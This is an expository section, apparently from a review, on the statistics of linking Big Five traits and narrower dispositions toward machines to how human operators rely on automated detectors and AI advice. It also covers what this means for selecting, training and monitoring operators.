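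Some links in personality research have held up in large samples, while others have disappeared. Beck and Jackson (2021), in *A Mega-Analysis of Personality Prediction*, combined data on 171,395 people from ten long-running studies and found that personality characteristics predicted later outcomes in areas such as health and work. Many early correlations between the Big Five and brain structure failed to replicate, as Wu and Chang (2025) recount in *From big associations to big practices*, and typical samples were too small to detect effects of a realistic size. *Nothing to see here*, a meta-analysis of that research, found conflicting results and no link that held across studies. Research on operators also has small samples and conflicting results, but this does not show that its links are equally illusory, because real but weak relations would also produce conflicting results in samples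 of 50.

### How many operators a study needs

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant result if a relation of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. In a study with 52 people, a correlation must be at least .27 to be significant. If the true correlation is .15, such a study will find a significant result only about 18% of the time. The table gives the power for three sample sizes, which are those of the drone studies by Hidalgo and colleagues and by Chung and Yang, and of the medical-screening task.

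| True correlation | 52 people | 130 people | 244 people | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 11% | 20% | 34% | 780 |
| .15 | 18% | 40% | 65% | 350 |
| .20 | 29% | 63% | 88% | 190 |

Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of people a study needs to detect it. Low power also makes studies appear to contradict each other. If two teams each test a true correlation of .15 with 130 operators, there is a 48% chance that only one will find a significant result.

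Estimating the size of a correlation also requires a large sample. Rolison cites a recommended minimum of 150 people. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) cites an argument that stable estimates need close to 250. Even with 250 people, the 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of .15 runs from about .03 to .27.

A clearly nonsignificant result can be weak evidence that no relation exists. In a US Army report, St. Onge found that people with more general trust in automation also reported more trust in a particular system (p = .047), but neither kind of trust significantly predicted how they used it (all p > .48). With 52 participants, a single test would give a p-value above .48 about 52% of the time if there were no relation, and about 32% of the time if the true correlation were .15. Such a result therefore favors no relation over a correlation of .15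 by less than 2 to 1.

To show that a relation is negligible, a study needs a narrow confidence interval around zero. An interval of ±.10 requires about 385 people. Nordhoff and Lehtonen's survey of 9,339 drivers estimated the relation between agreeableness and stated trust far more precisely than this, but none of the experiments described so far estimated the relation between a trait and reliance as precisely.

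### Why small studies exaggerate

If the true correlation is .15 and only correlations of at least .27 are significant, every significant result in the right direction is at least 1.8 times the true value. The next table shows the average sizes for samples of 52 people, ignoring plus and minus signs.

| True correlation | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant results |
|---|---|---|
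| 0 | 5% | .32 |
| .15 | 18% | .34 |
| .30 | 58% | .38 |

The right-hand column hardly changes, so a significant correlation from a study this small gives almost no information about the size of the true correlation. Hidalgo and colleagues found a link between risk propensity and blind reliance that corresponds to a correlation of about −.35. A significant result would be close to that size whether the true correlation was zero, weak or moderate.

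Small studies can also find a correlation in the wrong direction. If the true correlation is .05, about one in six significant results from studies of 52 people will have the opposite sign, compared with fewer than one in 100 if it is .15. Reversals between studies are therefore easier to explain by chance if the true correlations are close to zero.

This exaggeration affects a whole literature when significant results are more likely to be published. Suppose 100 teams each test a true correlation of .15 with 52 operators, and about 18 of them get a significant result. If journals publish all 18 and only 20 of the other 82, the published correlations will average about .22. A researcher who plans the next study around that figure will recruit about 160 people for 80% power, but the study will have only a 47% chance of detecting the true correlation. If it finds no significant correlation,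 it will seem to contradict the earlier work.

Selection can also happen within a paper, when researchers report only some of the outcomes they tested, and in a review that records only the results that papers highlight. A meta-analysis can partly correct for this by collecting correlations that papers left out. Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) asked researchers for unreported results for their US Air Force report, *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*. This helps fill gaps in published papers, but it doesn't account for studies that the reviewers don't know about.

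### Random error in the measures

The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people and not random error. Unreliable scores weaken correlations, which statisticians call attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

Suppose a trait truly correlates at .20 with reliance, the questionnaire has a reliability of .6, and the measure of reliance has a reliability of .5. The expected observed correlation is .20 × √(.6 × .5), or about .11. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 650 people, compared with about 190 if both measures were perfectly reliable.

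Short questionnaires make this problem worse. Soto (2020), in *Do Links Between Personality and Life Outcomes Generalize*, reports a reliability of .79 for the twelve agreeableness items of the Big Five Inventory–2, based on how strongly the items correlate with one another. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of shorter scales with items of the same quality. The table applies it to scales of the same length as those in the Mini-IPIP (four items) and the BFI-10 (two items), again assuming a true correlation of .20 and a reliability of .5 for reliance.

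| Items per trait | Predicted reliability | Expected correlation | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | .79 | .13 | 500 |
| 4 | .56 | .11 | 700 |
| 2 | .39 | .09 | 1,000 |

Real short scales may do better or worse than this. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* reports an F that implies a correlation of roughly .3 between the two agreeableness items of the BFI-10, which corresponds to a reliability of about .46. Agreement between items may understate how consistently people answer over time, because short scales often use items that cover different parts of a trait. Brady and colleagues found that short scales were widespread in automation research and that many papers did not report reliabilities, so readers of those papers cannot work out how much measurement error weakened the results.

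There is less evidence on how reliably reliance can be measured. Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, had 39 adults do the same task twice, two weeks apart. In each of 153 trials, participants predicted the result of a lottery after seeing the true odds and a video of a human adviser who was sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. The test-retest reliability of how often they followed the advice was below .5. Imprecise measurement explained part of the instability, and some of the rest may have been real changes in how people felt or behaved between sessions.

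People's tendency to follow advice can be more stable than that. In a card game with an artificial teacher, it correlated at about .73 between two adjacent days among 153 people. The analysis separated this tendency from the noise in single trials, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Neither task involved supervising an automated system, so a reliability of .5 for reliance is only a plausible guess.

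Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation. Dividing .11 by √(.6 × .5) gives .20. This estimate helps someone testing a theory, but an employer has to predict from the error-prone questionnaire score, for which the correlation is still .11. The correction leaves an observed correlation of zero at zero, and it widens the confidence interval by the same factor as it increases the correlation, so an inconclusive result stays inconclusive.

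### The reliability paradox

Tasks that produce dependable effects in groups can be poor at distinguishing individuals, which Hedge and colleagues call the reliability paradox. An experimental effect is easiest to demonstrate when everyone responds in the same way, but a correlation with a trait requires people to respond differently.

In one study, students did seven well-known laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the color of a word more slowly if the word spells a different color. Nearly every study finds this delay, but its reliability was only .60 in one group of students and .66 in another. Across the main measures of all seven tasks, reliabilities ranged from 0 to .82. An impulsivity questionnaire that the same students filled in had reliabilities between .70 and .91, so the students were not unusually inconsistent.

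The same thing could happen with automation. Suppose a detector becomes less accurate and operators' blind reliance falls by 20 percentage points on average. If the true drops have a standard deviation of 3 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5, the reliability of the measured drops is 3² / (3² + 5²), or .26. If the true drops instead have a standard deviation of 10 points, with the same measurement error, the reliability is .80. The average drop is the same in both cases, but a trait could predict individual drops much better in the second.

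The difference between two scores is often less reliable than either score, because subtraction removes much of what the scores have in common and keeps the error from both. In one of Hedge and colleagues' tasks, response times in two conditions had reliabilities of .74 and .66, but the difference between them had a reliability of only .40. If two trust ratings each have a reliability of .80 and correlate at .70, their difference has a reliability of (.80 − .70) / (1 − .70), or .33. Observed correlations with traits should therefore be weaker for a drop in trust after a false alarm, or a change in checking when danger rises, than for overall reliance.

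The paradox does not explain every weak result. In the medical-screening task, the standard deviation of students' use of the aid was about 30 percentage points. If each of the 100 choices had been independent, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of only about 5 points, which implies a reliability of about .97 within the session. The students therefore differed greatly and consistently, yet none of the Big Five traits predicted the differences. Their habits might still have changed by the following week, and a trait cannot predict a habit that someone adopted by accident that day. A lack of real differences between people better explains the weak results in Sharan and Romano's card game.

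*A psychometrics of individual differences in experimental tasks* recommends hierarchical models, which estimate the noise in single trials separately from the differences between people. But better analysis does not always uncover a hidden relation. Applying these models to Hedge and colleagues' data produced evidence that performance on the Stroop task was unrelated to performance on a similar task.

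### Student samples and effects that cancel out

Most experiments on automation use students, who may be more alike than operators in general. A narrow range of trait scores weakens correlations. If a trait correlates at .20 with reliance in the whole population, and its standard deviation among students is 70% as large, the correlation among students will be about .14.

Limited variation among students is probably not the main reason for the weak results. Hedge and colleagues found that their students' performance was not consistently less varied than that of samples from the general population. Soto compared 415 correlations between the Big Five and life outcomes in young adults and in samples that represented all ages. Of the 293 correlations that were at least .10 and significant in one or both groups, 23% differed meaningfully in strength. None was meaningful in both groups but in opposite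 directions. Soto's young adults came from an online panel, however, and students at a single university could be more alike.

A correlation can also be near zero because it measures only straight-line relations. Suppose operators with low, average and high conscientiousness follow an aid in 40%, 60% and 40% of trials. If the low and high groups are the same size, the correlation is exactly zero, even though conscientiousness is related to how often operators follow the aid. A plot of the two variables would show the curve.

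Opposite effects in different tasks can also cancel out. Brady and colleagues found that conscientious people did better at monitoring (r = .19) but slightly worse at multitasking (r = −.07), both statistically significant results. Conscientiousness could therefore be almost unrelated to performance in a job that combines the two. The average correlation they found between extraversion and performance with automation was near zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −.44 to .36, so the few available studies are compatible with a sizable relation in either direction. If effects do cancel out, results should differ between tasks by more than sampling error would produce, and the same differences should appear when researchers repeat the studies.

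### What size to expect

Large correlations are rare in research on personality and behavior. Hedge and colleagues cite a review of 708 correlations in which three quarters were .29 or below and fewer than 3% reached .50. Soto's results suggest that correlations are lower for broad traits. The median correlation between a Big Five trait and a life outcome was about .15, and it fell to about .06 after controlling for the other four traits. Because the traits overlap, part of an apparent effect of agreeableness, for example, may reflect conscientiousness. Coefficients should therefore be smaller in operator studies that enter all five traits in one regression than in those that report simple correlations.

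*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* found similarly small effects when it related the Big Five to characteristics of situations, such as duty and sociality. The standardized coefficients averaged .095 in absolute size in the laboratory and .089 in everyday life. The everyday study had more statistically significant results, mainly because its sample was much larger.

Weak trait effects can be real rather than noise. In *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes* (2019), Soto repeated tests of 78 published links, with a median of 1,504 participants. He found that 87% were significant in the expected direction, and the effects were typically 77% as strong as the originals. However, earlier researchers had already established these links well enough for a major review to include them, which is not true of most findings about operators.

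The replications also relied on self-reports. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Replicability Project Bolsters Research Correlating Personality Traits and Life Outcomes*, replication effects tended to be larger when the original study had measured the outcome by self-report. Someone who likes to present themselves well may do so on both the personality and outcome questionnaires, which raises the correlation. A log of how often an operator looks at an image does not have this bias. Correlations with outcomes such as education can be much smaller. *Intelligence, Personality, and the Prediction of Life Outcomes* lists average correlations with educational attainment of .074 for conscientiousness and .008 for agreeableness.

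For operators, the best available averages are somewhat higher. Brady and colleagues found that agreeableness correlated at .15 with performance with automation (p < .05) and moderately and significantly with stated trust. They suspect that the trust component of agreeableness explains the link with performance. However, the performance estimate rests on few studies, and better performance doesn't necessarily mean more reliance. Frey and colleagues' average correlation of .06 between risk questionnaires and behavioral tasks is a closer comparison for studies that relate a trait questionnaire to logged behavior. It is therefore reasonable to expect a correlation of about .05 to .10 between a Big Five trait and observed reliance. Detecting a correlation of that size with 80% power would take between 780 and 3,100 people.

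### When small effects add up

A small correlation can still matter if it affects many decisions. One version of this argument concerns prediction. Any single decision depends heavily on chance, but chance tends to average out over many. Suppose a trait correlates at .05 with a single decision to skip a check, and stable differences between operators account for 10% of the variance in such decisions. The trait's correlation with an operator's average over n decisions is then

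.05 × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × .10)).

The correlation is about .15 for 100 decisions, three times as high as for a single decision, and about .16 for 10,000. Most studies of reliance already average over dozens of trials, so their correlations already reflect most of this increase, and a weak one will not become strong over a career. The argument applies better to experiments with one decision per person, such as the flood barrier experiment.

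The consequences of a weak effect can accumulate over many decisions. Suppose a trait correlates at .10 with the percentage of "Clear" verdicts that operators accept without checking, and that percentage has a standard deviation of 30 points. An operator one standard deviation higher in the trait then skips, on average, 3 more checks per 100 "Clear" verdicts, or 300 more per 10,000. If "Clear" is wrong one time in 20, the operator misses about 15 more threats over those 10,000 verdicts. If it is wrong one time in 1,000, the expected increase is 0.3 threats.

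The value of those 300 checks depends on how many points an operator loses for each check and each missed threat. If a check loses 0.5 points and a missed threat loses 5, skipping the checks saves 150 points and loses 75 through 15 missed threats, so the more reliant operator does better. If a missed threat loses 100 points, skipping the checks still saves 150 points but loses 1,500, so the more reliant operator does worse.

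The difference between operators also cannot add up over 10,000 verdicts if experience with the detector erases it after 100, although it could still matter in a workplace that keeps bringing in new operators or systems. In a workforce with an ordinary mix of personalities, operators who score low on the trait miss fewer threats, which offsets the extra misses of those who score high. The trait then affects which operators miss threats, but not how many the workforce misses in total.

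## Better predictors, and selecting operators by trait

If a Big Five trait correlates with observed reliance at only about .05 to .10, a questionnaire that measures only a person's disposition toward machines may predict reliance better. Agreeableness, for example, covers how people treat relatives, colleagues and strangers, little of which bears on how they use a detector.

A tendency to trust machines is more closely tied to blind reliance on them than agreeableness is. Suppose this tendency correlates at .30 with blind reliance, and agreeableness correlates at .20 with the tendency. If agreeableness affects reliance only through the tendency, its correlation with reliance is .20 × .30, or .06. A researcher who measures the tendency itself needs about 85 people to detect its correlation with reliance at 80% power, while one who measures agreeableness needs about 2,200.

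A drawback of narrow measures is that they suit only narrow outcomes. An employer who wants people to arrive on time, write accurate reports and watch a detector carefully may learn more from measuring conscientiousness, which is probably related to all three.

### Dispositions toward machines

Propensity to trust machines is a stable tendency to trust automated systems before knowing a particular one. A typical questionnaire item is "Technology is reliable."

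The perfect automation schema, which Merritt and colleagues (2015) measured, has two parts, high expectations and all-or-none thinking. People with high expectations believe that automation almost never makes errors, and agree with items such as "Automated systems have 100% perfect performance." All-or-none thinkers believe that a machine is worthless once it errs, and agree with items such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken."

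Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) introduced complacency potential to identify people likely to monitor automation too little. Their questionnaire covers opinions of everyday machines, such as whether automated medical scanners give reliable diagnoses. Despite the name, a high score mostly shows that a person has a good opinion of machines, and that opinion may be correct.

In a meta-analysis for the US Air Force, Brady and colleagues found that stated trust correlated moderately with one part of the perfect automation schema, high expectations, but almost not at all with the other, all-or-none thinking. They caution that the studies all came from the same researchers and that the all-or-none items may measure the trait poorly. The near-zero correlation could also be the result of opposite effects cancelling out over a session. Merritt and colleagues found that all-or-none thinkers trusted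 an aid more at first and lost more trust when it made errors.

### Explaining reliance or restating it

In one study of doctors, the questionnaire on propensity to trust technology included "Technology is reliable," and the one on trust in a particular AI included "I believe in the system." A correlation between the two shows that people hold consistent opinions about machines, but it does not explain why one doctor trusts them and another does not.

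An employer can use a predictor of operators' behavior even if it doesn't explain that behavior. The evidence that measures of trust predict behavior is mixed. In an experiment by Alarcon and colleagues, propensity to trust other people predicted behavior where the Big Five did not. But St. Onge found that general trust in automation did not significantly predict how people used a system.

High expectations are a more plausible explanation for reliance, because an operator who thinks the detector never errs has no reason to look at the images. Researchers could test this by showing such operators the detector's true error rate. If the belief causes the reliance, the operators should then check the images more often.

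Chung and Yang measured both broad and narrow dispositions in their drone study, so their published averages can be used to compare the two. Differences between the three trust groups account for about 7% of the variance in high expectations, 5% in neuroticism, 4% in propensity to trust automation and 0.3% in agreeableness. These figures mostly fit the argument for narrow measures, but neuroticism, a broad trait, separated the groups slightly better than propensity to trust did.

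The scores for high expectations were also low. Even the oscillators, who scored highest, averaged 2.14 on a scale from 1 to 5. Hardly anyone believed that automation is almost perfect, so the questionnaire mostly separated people who firmly rejected the idea from people who mildly rejected it. Brady and colleagues recommend adding items that are easier to agree with.

### Art novices and dermatologists

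In *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance*, Küper and Krämer studied 250 people who sorted images of artworks by period with advice from an AI. Three characteristics predicted trust in the AI: propensity to trust, affinity for technology (enjoyment of exploring technical systems) and control beliefs (confidence in one's ability to master technology). Trust in turn affected reliance.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested similar characteristics in 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years of experience. Each doctor rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and could move the slider after seeing the AI's rating. The researchers told the doctors that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on 5 of the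 24 images.

The doctors hardly used the advice. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor's final answer was right in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When the first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept it in 487 of 569 cases (86%). The doctors' accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%. The main problem was disuse, since doctors who adopted every recommendation would have been right on 79% of the images.

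By these figures, doctors gave up right answers (14%) more often than they corrected wrong ones (10%). The scoring may partly explain this, because a rating counted as right only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. A doctor rating a malignant lesion could therefore lose a right answer by dropping from 62 to 58, but a doctor who started at 20 had to rise above 60 to gain one.

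The table shows which characteristics predicted trust and the two components of appropriate reliance. The links with reliance are indirect effects through trust.

| Characteristic | Trust in the AI | Switching to right advice | Resisting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust machines | Higher | More | Less |
| Medical experience | Lower | Less | More |
| Affinity for technology | No significant link | No significant link | No significant link |
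| Control beliefs | No significant link | No significant link | No significant link |
| Need for cognition (enjoying mental effort) | No significant link | No significant link | No significant link |

No characteristic was associated with higher levels of both components of appropriate reliance, so none predicted appropriate reliance as a whole. Experience and propensity to trust changed how much doctors relied on the AI, but did not make them better at judging when to rely on it. These results do not support the idea, which Küper and colleagues attribute to Lee and See, that people with a high propensity to trust better understand when automation deserves trust.

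The effects were also small. Each additional point on the five-point propensity scale was associated, through trust, with doctors switching to right advice 2.5 percentage points more often and resisting wrong advice 3 points less often. Over 24 images, the average doctor had about six chances to gain from the AI and between two and three chances to be misled by it. With an extra point of propensity, a doctor would therefore gain about 0.16 right answers and lose about 0.08, a net gain of less than 0.1.

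Küper and colleagues report that trust itself explained much more, 24.1% of the variance in switching to correct advice, but their test statistic (F = 13.9) implies only about 6%. The square root of .06 is about .24, so they probably reported the correlation instead of its square.

More experienced doctors relied on the AI less, although experience was not significantly related to accuracy in this task. The researchers had planned one model with all the characteristics, but it fitted the data poorly, so they analyzed each characteristic separately. Because experience and propensity to trust were related, these separate analyses cannot show whether each matters on its own. The doctors also appear to have answered the questionnaires after the task, so those disappointed by the AI may have rated both it and technology in general lower.

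Küper and colleagues suggest that affinity for technology and control beliefs mattered only in the art experiment because novices had little other basis for judging the advice, while dermatologists could use their knowledge of skin. That is plausible, but a significant result in one study and a nonsignificant one in another do not establish that the traits' effects differed. The studies also differed in their stakes and type of participant.

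### Ability and performance

Tests of mental ability predict performance with automation better than personality questionnaires do. The table gives average correlations from Brady and colleagues' meta-analysis. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that a person in the upper half on the characteristic is also in the upper half on performance, assuming both follow a bell curve.

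| Characteristic | Correlation with performance | Chance of upper-half performance |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial ability | .52 | 67% |
| Working memory | .43 | 64% |
| Attentional control (self-rated) | .33 | 61% |
| Video game experience | .30 | 60% |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | 58% |
| Agreeableness | .15 | 55% |
| Neuroticism | −.17 | 45% |

Spatial ability is skill at mentally rotating and transforming shapes, and working memory is the capacity to hold and use information for a short time. Brady and colleagues suggest using working memory to select operators and note that the US military probably already has suitable tests.

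The personality figures are less certain because few studies have examined the Big Five and performance with automation, too few to test whether the correlations depend on the task. For conscientiousness, the 95% confidence interval runs from .08 to .42, which corresponds to a 53% to 64% chance of upper-half performance. The meta-analysis also contains a puzzling correlation of .31 for boredom proneness. Brady and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of staying attentive, but that difficulty should make easily bored people perform worse, so the sign may be wrong.

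None of these figures measures overreliance. An operator with excellent spatial ability may score well simply by finding threats faster. Ability could still affect reliance by making checks quicker. An operator who needs two seconds to search the images loses less time on the tracking task than one who needs five, so checking is worthwhile for the faster operator in more situations. Brady and colleagues also cite studies in which people with better attentional control were less complacent.

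The meta-analysis by Brady and colleagues linked conscientiousness and agreeableness to higher stated trust. It left out behavioral measures of trust, so these results do not show that agreeable or conscientious operators check the automation less.

Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, combined data from 65 articles and found that human characteristics significantly predicted trust in AI. So did human abilities, the AI's performance, its other attributes and the context of use. An employer cannot infer from a significant result for a whole category which characteristic to measure, or how well it would predict one applicant's behavior. Individual predictors included the AI's reliability and its resemblance to a human, both of which a designer can change for every user at once without assessing their traits.

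### A model that predicts trust types

Chung and Yang went beyond correlations and tried to predict which of their three trust types a person belonged to. They used a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a person's scores that ends in a prediction. The tree used the seven characteristics on which the groups had differed, so it left out agreeableness and risk propensity.

The tree was right 70.0% of the time. Assigning every participant to the Bayesian decision maker group, without using the questionnaires, would have been just as accurate, because 91 of the 130 (70.0%) belonged to it.

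Comparing accuracy alone slightly undervalues the tree, because always guessing the largest group never identifies anyone outside it. Chung and Yang report that the tree correctly identified 88% of disbelievers and 100% of oscillators. If those rates held for new people, the tree could help decide who needs a closer look.

There are good reasons to doubt that these accuracy figures would hold for other people. Chung and Yang say they set aside 20% of the data, or 26 people, to test the tree. But 70.0% accuracy is impossible with 26 people, because 18 correct predictions give 69.2% and 19 give 73.1%. The reported figures fit the full sample, with 91 of 130 people classified correctly, including 22 of 25 disbelievers and all 14 oscillators. If Chung and Yang used the full sample, they tested the tree mostly on the people they had used to build it. They had also chosen the seven characteristics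 by comparing all 130 participants, so even a separate test group would not have been fully independent.

If the figures describe the full sample, the tree misclassified 36 of the 91 Bayesian decision makers, and about half of the people it labeled unusual were ordinary.

Even a perfect version would not identify operators who rely too much on automation, because an employer who screened out the two unusual types would keep the Bayesian decision makers, who had the highest rate of blind following.

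### Selecting operators

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants and wants to avoid the 100 who would rely most on the detector, so it rejects the 100 most agreeable. If agreeableness correlates at .15 with reliance, about 15 of those rejected would be among the 100 most reliant, compared with 10 if the employer rejected 100 people at random. The other 85 would be rejected unnecessarily, and 85 of the most reliant applicants would remain. If the employer instead selected on a narrower disposition that correlates at .30 with reliance, about 22 of those rejected would be among the most reliant.

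Uncertainty about the direction of the effect weakens the case for selecting operators by trait, even though weak predictors are common in hiring and a small improvement could be worth having if a missed threat kills people. In Nordhoff and Lehtonen's survey, agreeableness was associated with more trust in France and less in China. In Lin's experiment, conscientious operators followed the aid less, but only under high demand. A rule that works for one detector and workforce could therefore select the wrong people for another, and an employer would have to retest it whenever the system changed.

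Some predictors would also be unfair to use for selection, even if they worked. One of the seven characteristics in Chung and Yang's tree is belief in distinct gender roles, and few people would accept losing a job over their answers to such questions. A cut-off on neuroticism could exclude women and people with anxiety disorders more often, because women score higher than men on average and the items overlap with symptoms of anxiety.

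Applicants can also fake their answers. Someone applying to monitor a radar screen can guess that the employer does not want a person who agrees that automated systems are 100% perfect. The narrow questionnaires are probably easier to fake than the Big Five ones, because their purpose is more obvious. Faking would weaken the correlation and penalize applicants who answer honestly. A high score on a test of spatial ability is much harder to fake.

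### Training and adapting systems

Trainees have less reason to lie if their answers affect only what they practice. The perfect automation schema seems particularly useful for training, because a trainer can address a mistaken belief directly. A trainee who expects no errors could practice with a detector that misses threats, and an all-or-none thinker could practice with one that makes errors but still improves the trainee's score.

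Küper and colleagues recommend that systems help users spot the AI's errors if they are less experienced and have a high propensity to trust, and encourage experienced doctors to reconsider their first judgment. Their own data provide only weak support for dividing doctors by experience. Accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points among doctors with up to five years of experience and by 1.1 points among the rest, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Since both groups ignored most of the good advice, the same training might help both.

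A system could also adapt to its operator. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes using personal factors to choose the initial settings, then adjusting them to how much the person actually relies on the automation. For example, if an operator has a high propensity to trust, a detector might at first require them to open the images before accepting "Clear," then drop the requirement if they check anyway.

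They designed a game to study this. Players sort shapes on a conveyor belt and can hand over any share of the work, from 0% to 100%, to an automated partner that can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the shapes in time. They planned to recruit about 100 Americans and compare the share each person hands over with what the partner can do. Handing over less than the partner could manage is not necessarily a mistake, because the game sets the belt's speed so that each player can sort 80% of the shapes alone. A player may therefore need to hand over only about 20%, however capable the partner is. The paper contains no results yet.

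If a trait correlates at .15 with reliance, initial settings based on it would overestimate reliance for about 45% of the operators who score in the upper half on that trait.

### Measuring checking directly

The alternative is to watch what operators do. The students in Hass's medical-screening task differed widely in how often they used the aid. If each student had a steady rate of use and made each choice independently, a single choice would correlate at about .62 with that rate, and the average of ten choices at about .93. One observed decision would therefore predict a student's rate of use in that session better than any of the Big Five questionnaires did.

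Habits may change between sessions. But even if students' underlying rates correlated at only .50 from one week to the next, ten observed choices would still correlate at about .46 with the next week's rate, three times the correlation of .15 assumed for a trait.

Applicants who know that someone is watching them take a behavioral test may check the detector's verdicts more than they would on an ordinary night shift. In a short test, the detector must make frequent errors, and a person who checks a detector that is wrong one time in four may stop checking one that is wrong one time in 1,000. The rate of checking also does not show whether the operator checks at the right times. A fair test would include both correct and incorrect verdicts, tell operators how much each mistake and each check lowers their score, and compare their scores with that of the best possible strategy.

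Employers could instead use records from real work, and occasionally insert a false "Clear". This would avoid the artificial setting, but it would put operators under constant surveillance. If their pay depended on the number of checks, they could open each image for half a second without looking at it. Operators would have less reason to do this if employers used the records to decide who needs practice, and not to decide pay or dismissal.
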